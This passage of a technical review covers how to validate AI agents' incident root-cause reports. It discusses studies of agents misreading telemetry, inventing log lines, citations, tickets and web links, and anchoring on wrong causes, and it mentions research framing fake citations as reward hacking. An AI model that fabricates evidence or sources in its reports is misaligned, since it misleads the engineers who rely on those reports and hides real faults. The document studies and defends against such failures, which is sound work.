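The most common failure was "hallucination in interpretation", in which the agent retrieved real data but gave it a meaning that the values didn't support. It occurred in 71.2% of runs, ranging from 66.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 79.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. These rates don't measure how often the agent made up data. The test was the question "Did the agent misinterpret what the data means?", so minor and fatal misreadings would both count.

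Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design because all five models had similarly high rates. That is plausible, but they didn't test the models in a different agent, so the cause could also be a weakness the models share.

Lu and colleagues examined newer models in August 2026 and used narrower definitions. Their category "semantics misread" includes cases where an agent confuses the service making a call with the service receiving it. For example, the checkout service may record a timeout because the payments service responded too slowly, and the agent may read this as a fault in checkout.

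| Study | Models | Runs counted | Type of misreading | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Five models from 2025 | All 1,675 | Any misinterpretation of data | 71.2% |
| Lu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 with a wrong diagnosis | Semantics misread | 86.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-plus | 104 with a wrong diagnosis | Semantics misread | 61.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-plus and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | All 684 on a second benchmark | Semantics misread | 11.8% |

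Sonnet 4.6 was wrong in only 50 of 500 cases, so its 86% represents 43 wrong diagnoses. The misreading contributed to these errors, or at least accompanied them. The rate in the last row is much lower partly because that row also includes correct diagnoses.

Agents also misread missing data. In 30% of Sonnet 4.6's failures and 44.2% of Qwen3.5-plus's, the agent took a lack of data or a flat metric as a sign that a component was healthy. A crashed service may log nothing, so the agent can wrongly rule out the component that failed.

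Neither study reports separately how often models invent log lines or measurements. The closest category in the second study is a state for the cause that wasn't on the list the model had to choose from. This error appeared in 82% of Sonnet 4.6's failures and 20.2% of Qwen3.5-plus's. A program can easily catch it by comparing the answer with the list.

Results for a more recent model also suggest that interpretation is a major weakness. *CTBench* (2026) tests agents on faults in telecom networks. GPT-5.5, running in the Codex coding agent, failed 66 of 126 diagnosis tasks. The researchers read the failed runs and found that the agents had often issued the right commands and seen useful evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion. Looking up each cited item would therefore miss a large share of the errors in such reports.

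Telling a model to be careful doesn't seem to help much. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 OpenRCA cases with a description of the common mistakes. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning, then misread the data about as often as before. Lu and colleagues added instructions and tools that made agents examine their evidence more carefully. Diagnoses improved overall, but the rate of semantics misreads went from 11.8% to 13.6%, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

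Automated detectors also have trouble with subtler errors. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled five types of hallucination in records of industrial agents' runs. Nearly half of the affected runs contained more than one type. Some detectors were good at deciding whether a run contained a hallucination but still misclassified the subtlest types. The best warning sign was a rating of how clearly the agent justified its steps. It scored 0.908 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.689 for the best classifier trained on whole runs. Such a rating could help a team choose which runs to check closely, but it can't replace checking them.

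### Preventing invention by design

Some systems give the model fewer chances to invent evidence. *Log-Insight* (2026) uses ordinary code to calculate which details are unusually common in error logs, and copies the figures into the report unchanged. One such detail was a server address that appeared in 15.3% of error logs and no success logs. According to the system's developers, an engineer can confirm such a figure with a database query in under 30 seconds.

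Another approach is to show the model the raw output. OpenRCA's agent has two parts, a controller that reasons and an executor that writes and runs code. The controller normally receives only the executor's summary, so it can't detect when the code measured something other than what the controller specified. Kim and colleagues also gave the controller the code and its full output. Communication errors fell by about 14 percentage points with GPT-5 mini and 15 with Claude Sonnet 4. Fully correct diagnoses rose only slightly, for example from one to three with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a small set of Bank cases.

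EviRCA doesn't let the model write queries. Its code first works out what is normal for each metric over the whole day. It then flags large departures that last for several consecutive readings, and adds failed or slow calls from the traces and unusual bursts of log messages. If several programs on one machine slow down together, the code creates an evidence card for the machine. If nothing is clearly abnormal, it passes along the nearest candidates and marks them as weak.

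Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a Telecom failure between 04:00 and 04:30. The code produced six cards: two for databases with brief connection spikes, two for slow programs and two for machines with high CPU. The system's overall performance didn't worsen until 04:19, so the model rejected the database spikes from around 04:02 as too early. One of the slow programs had high CPU from 04:19 onward, while another program on the same machine was healthy. The model correctly identified the slow program, rather than the machine, as the cause.

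With this design, the model can't write a faulty query or make up a field name, and the time in its answer comes from a card. Wang and colleagues' claim that the model can no longer invent data points is true only of the cards, because a model can still write a number that appears on none of them. EviRCA largely avoids this problem because its answer consists only of a time, a component and a reason. A system that writes full reports would need to insert the measurements with code, as Log-Insight does.

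The roughly threefold gain in accuracy over OpenRCA's agent is strong evidence for the design as a whole. EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often either system invented evidence, so it is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from preventing invention.

The main risk is that the code misses the fault, because the model has little chance of finding it afterwards. In 89.6% of the Market system's failed cases with network faults, the cards never included the faulty component. The design also depends on having the right telemetry. Without traces, its accuracy on Telecom fell from 62.7% to 17.6%. Simplification can also remove useful details. When Riddell and colleagues prepared alerts for their own experiments, they kept only the first of many similar log messages, which hides how often such messages occurred.

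The cards also leave out most normal readings. A database CPU of 35% would probably not get a card, so a validator given only the cards would have no measurement to refute the 97%. The validator still needs access to the raw telemetry.

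## Detecting cited documents that do not exist or do not say what is claimed

Claims 3 and 4 in the fictional report are about a past incident, INC-2217, so no log or metric can confirm them. A diagnosis may also cite a runbook (a team's written instructions for handling a known problem), a vendor's advisory, a vulnerability identifier, a web page or a research paper. For each source, the validator checks, in order, whether it exists, whether its details match the citation, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) proposes the same order for checking student dissertations. This order saves work because a look-up takes seconds and careful reading takes much longer.

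Most measurements of invented sources concern scholarly references, which researchers can check against public indexes. The three checks also apply well to incident reports, but the error rates there are probably different.

### Does the source exist?

The validator searches by identifier if the citation gives one, and then by title, allowing for typing errors and shortened titles. What a failed search means depends on the kind of source:

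| Source | Where to look | What a failed search can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Past incident | Ticket system, including archived tickets | The ticket almost certainly doesn't exist |
| Runbook | Document store and its version history | Invented, renamed or deleted |
| Vulnerability identifier | Public vulnerability catalogue | Invented, or reserved but not yet published |
| Vendor advisory | Vendor's site, logged in if necessary | Invented, withdrawn or restricted to customers |
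| Web page | The address, then a web archive | Invented, dead or blocked |
| Research paper | Several indexes | Invented, or missing from those indexes |

A validator can search a company's ticket system completely, which nobody can do with the scientific literature. If the search doesn't find a cited ticket, the ticket almost certainly doesn't exist, as long as the validator has permission to see every ticket and the company hasn't moved old ones elsewhere. If an index doesn't cover the kind of document cited, the validator should mark the citation "unverifiable" rather than "invented".

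Finding a match in a ticket system is weaker evidence of a genuine citation than finding one in the literature, because tickets usually have consecutive numbers and a made-up number may well belong to a real ticket. The validator should also look in the investigation record for the tool call that returned the ticket. A general-purpose model is unlikely to have seen a company's private tickets in training, so if the number appears in neither the alert nor any tool result, the model probably guessed it.

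Looking up a cited record is more dependable than asking a model whether it exists. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, gave ChatGPT 100 made-up CVE identifiers, the numbers under which a public catalogue lists known software vulnerabilities. ChatGPT wrote a believable advisory for 97 of them. When asked whether the identifiers were real, it flagged none as fake. Newer models may do better, but checking the catalogue takes only a single query.

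### Do the details match?

Next, the validator opens the record the identifier leads to and compares its title, date and author with those in the citation. For an advisory, the product and version matter most, because a fault in release 2.7 may not exist in release 2.8.

The validator has to check that the identifier and the title belong to the same document, because both can be real but refer to different ones. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

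In one study, 26 models without web search were asked to supply a missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages. Among the references that named a real paper and had a working identifier, 97.1% gave the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. When the author list was wrong, the model had typically got the first author right and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave real papers with working identifiers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but the author lists were right in 78.7% of Opus's references and only 28.7% of Sonnet's. A checker that compared only titles and years would have missed this difference.

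Mismatches in incident reports can be more serious than a wrong co-author. Abdullah and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to describe 100 real vulnerabilities from their identifiers, all of which would pass an existence check. Ninety-six of the advisories looked believable, but the reviewer judged 95 of the descriptions to be totally different from the official ones.

Runbooks and advisories also change, so the citation should include a version or date. Otherwise the validator may mark an accurate citation as wrong because someone has since rewritten the cited passage.

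### Does the source support the sentence?

The report should cite a specific passage, not just a document. The validator reads that passage and enough of the surrounding text to catch any conditions, then compares it with the exact claim. For example, an advisory might warn that a database driver leaks connections when an optional cache is on. A report that cites the advisory for "this driver leaks connections" omits that condition, and the cache may be off in the shop's system.

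This check requires judgment and takes time, so Ali and Elawady reserve it for a sample of citations, prioritizing those that support the central claims. In a root-cause analysis, these are the sources cited for the cause and any advisory used to justify the fix.

A model judge can help read cited documents, but it may not detect that it has the wrong one. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models about 500 vulnerabilities but supplied text about the wrong vulnerability each time. The models often treated the text as correct and reasoned from it. A program should therefore compare the identifier in the citation with the one in the retrieved text before a model judge reads them.

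There is less evidence on unsupported claims than on invented sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 audit of search engines that write answers, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Current systems may do better, but the figure suggests that unsupported claims can be far more common than invented sources.

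### Checking INC-2217

According to the fictional report, incident INC-2217 had the same cause as the current outage. The validator looks up the number with an account that can read every ticket and finds nothing. The newest ticket is INC-1904, so the company hasn't issued that number yet.

To rule out a typing error, the validator tries INC-1227, which is about a delayed delivery feed. It then searches for earlier incidents involving payments or database load and finds none that describes a database overload. The investigation record also contains no ticket search. The validator marks claim 3 as contradicted, and claim 4 fails too, because a nonexistent ticket can't contain a cause. The pool messages are the only listed evidence left for claim 5.

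Now suppose that INC-2217 exists but describes an outage caused by an expired security certificate, not the overloaded database that the report claims. The ticket passes the existence check. It also passes the check of details, because the report gives only a ticket number. The validator finds the error in the support check, by opening the ticket and reading the cause that the engineers recorded. If the report had called the ticket "INC-2217, database overload", the check of details would already have exposed the mismatch. A team should therefore require a title and date with every ticket number.

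The validator has to read the ticket's final conclusion, because early comments often contain guesses. If an engineer had written "looks like database overload" an hour before a colleague found the certificate, a search for those words would wrongly confirm claim 4.

A wrongly cited ticket can still be useful. If INC-2217 described a release that had shrunk a connection pool, claim 4 would be false as written, because the report gives an overloaded database as the cause. But the ticket would lead the engineers to the real fault, so the validator should pass it on to them.

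### How often models invent references

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science. They searched for each title in academic databases and on the web, and counted a reference as invented if they found no title at least 90% similar. By this measure, about half of the 331,809 references they could read were invented. The rate ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for a small model from Tencent, with GPT-5 at 50.92%.

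The rates also varied by subject and date. The same DeepSeek model invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Across all models, the rate rose from 27.61% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Models may have similar trouble with recent advisories, which are often the ones an engineer needs.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared ten models in four academic domains and found rates of fabricated citations from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate than Haiku 4.5, at 48.8%, so newer models don't always fabricate fewer citations.

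| Study | Models | What the models had to supply | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | Reference lists in computer science | 14.23% to 94.93% |
| Naser | 10 | References in four domains | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | One missing biomedical reference | 10.2% to 98.4% |

In the study by Topaz and colleagues, the five newest models, released in 2026, invented 35.3% of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate overall, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references. Declining is the right response for a model that can't look anything up, but only two of the 26 models did so in more than 3% of cases.

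The wording of a request also affects whether models invent citations. Naser's models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. Asking for citations raised the rate of invention by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained versions than in the base models. The study covers only open-weight models without a search tool. Still, requiring a source for every claim in a root-cause analysis could lead an agent to invent sources unless it can search for them and is allowed to report that it found none.

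People remove many, but not all, invented references before publication. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from computer science conferences. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025, from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 2.5 million papers, reports a sharp rise in nonexistent references.

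None of these studies tested tickets or runbooks. They mostly measured what models can recall, whereas a diagnostic agent may be able to search the ticket system. The rate in incident reports could therefore be much lower, particularly if the agent is allowed to cite only documents that a search returned.

### Invented links and how to correct them

Rao and colleagues studied systems that can search the web, which makes them closer to diagnostic agents. They tested the web addresses in answers from ten models and agents. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open. To separate dead pages from invented ones, the researchers looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They found no copy for 3% to 13% of all addresses, which suggests that those pages never existed. These figures are estimates, because a real page that nobody archived would also count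 as invented.

Two of the ten systems were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports with sources. Google's agent had the highest share of apparently invented addresses, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. About two-thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's agent were to pages that had once existed.

The researchers then built a correction tool called urlhealth. It tries to open an address, checks the archive if the page is missing, and labels the address live, dead, probably invented or unknown. A model can call the tool, replace any address that fails, and test again. On 435 questions, the share of addresses that didn't open fell sharply:

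| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The model has to be capable enough to use the tool's results. In an early trial, GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still failed.

These are large improvements for a program of 83 lines, and a team could build a similar loop around its ticket system. But the tool tests only whether a page opens. A model could pass that test by replacing an invented address with the address of a real page about something else, so the validator still has to check the details and whether the page supports the claim.

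### How well automatic checkers work

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, compared checkers on a set of 2,526 references, some real and some with one of 14 kinds of error. The errors ranged from obvious ones, such as a date in the future, to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The benchmark covers only whether a reference exists and has the right details, not whether it supports a claim. These are some of the results:

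| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up of document identifiers only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database look-ups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Database access helped GPT-5.1 catch more faulty references, but it still flagged nearly half of the real ones. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. They recommend flagging a reference only if several sources lack it or its details conflict with a record, and letting a person decide if just one source lacks it.

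The combination in the last row applies this principle. A program with fixed rules decides the clear cases, and a model with look-up tools examines the uncertain ones. Kim and colleagues treat the combination's result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

For deployment, the researchers consider the false alarm rate more important than the share of errors caught, because a person has to review every flag. If only 2% of references are faulty, even the best independent checkers produce 6 to 10 flags for each real error. Changing only the wording of the instructions shifted a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a team should test its own prompt before relying on it. Recent documents are more likely to be flagged wrongly. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% of older ones.

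Artificial test cases can give a misleading picture of a checker. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, used one set of references in which the fakes were deliberately altered or invented, and another collected from real manuscripts. The shares of real references that each checker wrongly flagged, calculated from their counts, differ widely between the two:

| Checker | Generated set | Real-world set |
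|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 3.8% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the real references in the generated set but almost half of those in the real-world set. Inconsistent formatting and missing details in real manuscripts probably explain part of this, although Sonnet 4.5 did better on the real-world set. CiteAudit's own system was more stable, with accuracy falling from 96.6% to 94.9%. The share of its flags that were correct fell more, from 94.7% to 74.9%, mostly because fake references made up 41% of the generated set and only 14% of the real-world set.

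Citations also need to specify the version of the source. For example, Rao and colleagues cite CiteAudit for 97% accuracy on generated cases and 90% on real ones, but its current tables give 94.9% on real cases. They may have read an earlier version, but a validator with only the current text would mark their 90% figure as wrong.

Results for models that judge references also depend heavily on the test. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references. Even with online search enabled, average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. Shi and colleagues noticed that models don't reliably run a search when told to, which could partly explain the low accuracy. In Ali and Elawady's pilot with newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 caught all ten nonexistent references and Gemini Flash 3.5 caught nine. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small, and Ali and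 Elawady don't report how many of the 80 genuine references the models wrongly flagged.

### Why a flag should lead to review before rejection

Xu and colleagues ran their program on 2.2 million published references, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and found that 51.4% were valid, 19.4% pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 29.2% were wrong or untraceable. If a publisher had automatically rejected every flagged reference, most rejections would have been mistakes.

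When a program classes a real reference as invented, the cause is often an incomplete index. Naser had a model with web search recheck 75 references that his program had classed as invented, and the model found that eight were real.

Formatting and shortened titles can also make a real source hard to find. One paper in Xu and colleagues' audit cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", and neither Google Scholar nor DBLP, an index of computer science papers, returned a match. After a long manual search, the reviewers found a paper by the same authors at the same venue with a much longer title, so the citation was wrong but not invented. Engineers shorten the names of runbooks and tickets in the same way.

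Web links fail for harmless reasons too. In tests, urlhealth classified 10% to 20% of addresses as "unknown", often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. Rao and colleagues checked 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely blocked. A link to a vendor's support site could fail for the same reason if the validator isn't logged in.

When a validator flags a citation, it should state which sources it searched, which account it used and what it found, so that a reviewer can repeat the search or look elsewhere. During an outage, engineers can set the citation aside as unconfirmed, check whether the diagnosis still has enough support without it, and leave the review for later.

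## Testing whether the evidence supports the stated cause

Claim 5 in the fictional report is that database overload caused the checkout failures. Only the pool messages are left to support it. They are genuine, so the validator has to decide whether they support blaming the database.

### How true observations can fail to support a cause

A connection pool that is too small can produce "pool exhausted" messages. An overloaded database can also produce them, because slow queries make each request keep its connection longer.

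Bayes' rule shows why such evidence doesn't help. When the validator compares two causes, A and B, each new piece of evidence changes the odds between them as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)

If nine in ten outages of either kind produce pool messages, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, and the odds stay the same. If database queries slow down sharply in 80% of overloads but in only 10% of outages from a small pool, finding such a slowdown would multiply the odds of an overload, as opposed to a small pool, by eight. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a validator can usually judge whether an observation would be just as likely under another cause.

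A true observation can also be older than the incident, or describe a symptom. In the wrong diagnoses that Lu and colleagues examined, the agent often trusted the most prominent anomaly without working out whether it was a cause or a symptom. This happened in 42.0% of the cases with Sonnet 4.6 and 32.7% of those with Qwen3.5-plus. The researchers also recorded which checks the agent had failed to make:

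| What the agent failed to do | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Test the claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Check the resources or restarts of a named component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Drop an early hypothesis when later evidence conflicted with it | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Compare the data with a healthy period before the incident | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Check that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |
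| Check whether similar components showed the same signal | 2.0% | 25.0% |

These figures cover only wrong diagnoses, so they can't show how often correct diagnoses had the same gaps. On a second benchmark, where the researchers labelled every run, wrong diagnoses averaged 3.29 kinds of failure and correct ones averaged 0.71.

### Time order

A cause has to begin before its effect. The validator lists when each event started and checks whether the order matches the one the report implies. In the shop's record, release 2.8 arrived at 13:58, the pool messages began at 14:03, and the checkout errors jumped at 14:05.

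The time of an alert is a poor substitute for the time a problem began, because an alert fires only after a measurement has crossed a limit. Measurements taken once a minute can't show which of two events within the same minute came first, so the validator should record their order as unknown.

The validator also needs data from before the incident. If payments had logged the same number of pool messages every afternoon for a month, those messages would not explain why checkout failed today.

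Passing this test only weakly supports a cause. Dozens of harmless events precede any outage, and a model can easily pick one and write an explanation that blames it.

### A possible path from cause to symptom

A fault can cause a symptom only if it has a route to the place where the symptom appears. It can spread through calls between services or through something they share, such as a machine. The validator writes down the route the report implies and checks each link against a map of the system.

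*PropLLM* (2026), a method for diagnosing network faults, automates this step. For each claim in the model's explanation, it checks whether the network map shows a connection, whether the order of events matches the direction of spread, and whether there is a precedent among past faults. If a claim fails, the model must rewrite the explanation. The first two tests suit most systems. The third would count against a correct diagnosis of a fault that has never happened before.

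A path on the system map is far from proof that the fault followed it. Riddell and colleagues asked models for three possible causes per incident, each with a path, and counted a path as valid if all its links existed on the map. On the Market data from OpenRCA, Llama 3.3 with search tools gave at least one valid path in 73% of runs, but its three answers included the right component and type of fault in only 1.7%. In a densely connected system, almost any two components have a valid path between them.

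The validator should therefore look for signs of the fault on each link during the incident. If payments caused the checkout failures, the traces should contain slow or failed calls from checkout to payments. Agents skipped this check more often than any other in the table above.

Shared machines need separate attention because they don't appear as calls between services. When Riddell and colleagues removed the trace alerts from the input, the share of valid paths usually rose, by up to 28 percentage points. When the alerts were included, the models focused on those calls and missed other relationships, such as which machine a service ran on.

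### Rival causes and contrary evidence

The validator writes down at least one alternative to the stated cause, works out what each cause predicts, and looks in the record for an observation on which the predictions differ. If there isn't one, the validator can run a new read-only query. If the query doesn't distinguish the causes either, the report should name them all.

The validator should also search for evidence against the stated cause, because the agent may have stopped looking once it had a plausible answer. One way is to work out what else would be true if the report were right, then check whether it is. For example, an overloaded database should slow every service that uses it, so a service that uses the database heavily and still runs normally is strong evidence against that cause.

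Lu and colleagues describe an incident in which a slow disk on a storage machine delayed responses in other parts of the system. The agent diagnosing the incident blamed an advertising service that produced errors all the time, and never examined the storage machines. When the researchers added their DiagGuard tool to the same agent, it went on to examine the storage machines and found the one with the slow disk.

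DiagGuard gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query. It also has the agent review its approach at the start and reconcile its draft answer with the evidence at the end. On 400 incidents with the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 47.6% with these reviews alone and to 52.5% with the data profile as well, averaged over five runs. In tests of six agents on another benchmark, the share of runs with an untested link fell only from 57.3% to 44.7%.

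### Testing a cause by changing the system

Logs show which events happened together. An experiment can provide stronger evidence of the cause because the engineer chooses what to change and when. The usual experiment during an outage is a rollback, a return to the previous release.

A rollback reverses everything in the release and often restarts the program, so engineers can't tell from a recovery which change mattered. Traffic may also fall at the same moment. Engineers can run a cleaner experiment by changing one setting on one running copy of the service and leaving the others alone. If only the changed copy recovers, they can rule out most coincidences.

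Some experiments are too dangerous to run on a live system. For example, rolling back a release could cause a failure if the new version changed the format of stored data so that the old one can't read it, and repeating a payment request could charge a customer twice. Engineers can run these experiments on a test system with similar traffic instead, though a failure that depends on the exact load may not appear there. A person should approve any experiment on a live system.

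### Database overload or a small connection pool?

The shop's record suggests an obvious rival to database overload, the cut from 50 connections to 5 in release 2.8. The validator compares what the two causes predict and runs new queries for the third and fourth rows:

| Observation | If the database was overloaded | If the pool was too small | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool messages in payments | Likely | Likely | Present from 14:03 |
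| Database CPU | Usually high | Normal | 35% |
| Time a payments request holds a connection | Longer than before | Unchanged | 50 milliseconds before and during the outage |
| Other services that use the database | Slower | Normal | Normal |
| Recent change to the pool | Not expected | Expected | From 50 to 5 at 13:58 |

The first row is the only evidence left from the original report, and it doesn't distinguish between the causes. Each of the other rows supports the small pool as the cause. The third row is the strongest evidence because it also covers overloads that wouldn't show up in CPU usage, such as slow disks.

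The release came five minutes before the first pool message, which seems to count against the small pool as the cause. Little's law, from queueing theory, can be used to test whether the delay makes sense. Under this law, the average number of connections in use equals the number of requests per second multiplied by the time each request holds a connection.

At 13:58, payments received 80 requests a second, which needed 80 × 0.05 = 4 connections on average, so five were just about enough. At 14:03, traffic passed 100 requests a second, the most that five connections can serve (5 / 0.05), and by 14:05 it had reached 122. About 22 of every 122 requests, or 18%, could not get a connection in time, which matches the failure rate at checkout.

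The old pool of 50 connections would have been easily large enough. At 122 requests a second, it would have run out only if each request had held its connection for about 410 milliseconds, eight times as long as it did.

The validator marks claim 5 as contradicted and names the small pool as the best-supported cause. An engineer could test this by restoring the pool to 50 on one copy of payments. If the small pool is the cause, requests to that copy should succeed while requests to the other copies keep failing.

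### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

Riddell and colleagues studied in more detail the mistakes models make when reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. Their experiment, published in January 2026, removed most other difficulties. Ordinary code turned the telemetry into alerts, and the models could look up a map of the system. Each incident had a single fault, and the model had to list the three most likely causes in order.

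The researchers tested six open-weight models with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They used 152 faults from a test system called MicroSS and 148 from OpenRCA's Market data. The models answered in a single pass, alternated between reasoning and tool calls, or wrote a plan and then carried it out. DeepSeek-R1 only answered in a single pass, because it couldn't call tools. Varying the combinations and formats of the input brought the total to 48,000 runs, which took 228 days of computing time.

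Accuracy was low even under these conditions. The best model, the larger Qwen 3, had the right component and fault type among its three answers in at most 36% of runs on MicroSS and 9% on Market. Tools and plans rarely helped this model name the cause, and they often made the smaller models worse at it.

To find out why, the researchers read 170 outputs and developed a list of 16 failures:

| Group | Failure | What the model does |
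|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites alerts or measurements that it never received |
| General | Temporal misordering | Treats a later event as the cause of an earlier one |
| General | Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link that neither the alerts nor the map supports |
| General | Evidential insufficiency | Draws a conclusion from weak or unspecific evidence |
| General | Anchoring bias | Settles on one cause too early and neglects others |
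| General | Invalid inference pattern | Commits a logical fallacy |
| General | Internal contradiction | Makes statements that can't all be true |
| Diagnostic | Metric interpretation error | Misunderstands what a measurement means |
| Diagnostic | Confused provenance | Blames the component where the symptom appeared |
| Diagnostic | Unjustified instance specificity | Blames one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out |
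| Diagnostic | Arbitrary evidence selection | Picks some alerts and ignores others without a sound reason |
| Procedural | Failure to update belief | Keeps a claim after new evidence contradicts it |
| Procedural | Simulation or role confusion | Treats an imagined tool result as real |
| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Speculates at length or in circles |
| Procedural | Repetition or failure to resume | Repeats itself and makes no progress |
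| Procedural | Arithmetic or aggregation error | Miscalculates |

GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 runs, and two researchers reviewed a sample of 30. The average run contained about five kinds of failure. The most common were general failures that affect a single proposed cause, such as weak evidence, unsupported causal links and invented alerts.

For each failure, Riddell and colleagues compared the share of runs that were correct with the failure and without it. The risk difference is the first share minus the second, and the relative risk is the first divided by the second. For example, if 20% of runs with a failure and 40% of runs without it were correct, the risk difference would be −20 percentage points and the relative risk would be 0.5.

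Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary selection of evidence and failure to update. Runs with any one of these were correct less than 0.55 times as often as runs without it, a drop of at least 15 percentage points. A validator can look for all four in the investigation record, for example by checking whether the agent ever ran a query that could have disproved its first idea.

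These are associations, so they don't show that the failures caused the wrong answers. A difficult incident could make a model both repeat itself and guess wrong. Execution errors, such as exceeding the limit on steps, also distort some of the results. In runs with a written plan, excessive speculation was associated with wrong answers, but 80.6% of those speculative runs also had an execution error. In runs that alternated reasoning and tool calls, where such errors were rare, speculation was associated with correct answers instead.

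Confused provenance and insufficient evidence also appeared to help, because of how runs were scored. A run counted as correct if any of its three causes was right, and as having a failure if any of the three had one. Suppose a model correctly names the small pool first, then adds database overload and a network fault because it must give three causes. The run counts as correct, but it also counts as having a failure because the evidence for the other two causes is weak. Riddell and colleagues saw models add poorly supported second and third causes in this way.

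The models were small or came from 2024 and 2025, so their accuracy and failure rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems perform. For privacy, Riddell and colleagues chose models that a company could run on its own machines. But the failures haven't disappeared. Sonnet 4.6 kept to an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence in 28.0% of the wrong diagnoses that Lu and colleagues examined, or 14 of its 500 cases.

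### Right answers without a complete explanation

An agent can also name the right cause without showing how that cause produced the symptom. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this. Its 500 incidents come from faults that researchers had deliberately injected, so the team could start from a known cause and trace its effects forward to the symptom.

Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About one in five of the correct answers lacked a sound explanation. (Lu and colleagues cite both figures as shares of agents, but they are shares of cases.) Naming one correct service is a lenient test, and agents gave the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases.

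Lu and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared each agent's map of how the fault spread with a map that people had checked. They scored the links as follows:

link score = 2 × links in both maps / (links in the agent's map + links in the correct map)

In the shop, the correct map has one link, from payments to checkout. The fictional report implies two, from the database to payments and from payments to checkout. Its score would be 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67, even though it starts from the wrong cause.

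Even in runs where they named the right service, none of the ten combinations of agent and model had an average link score above 0.67, and the weakest averaged 0.15. Replacing Qwen3.5-plus with Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the link score for correct diagnoses rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give a better account of how the failure spread, so a validator should check the links even when the model has a good record.

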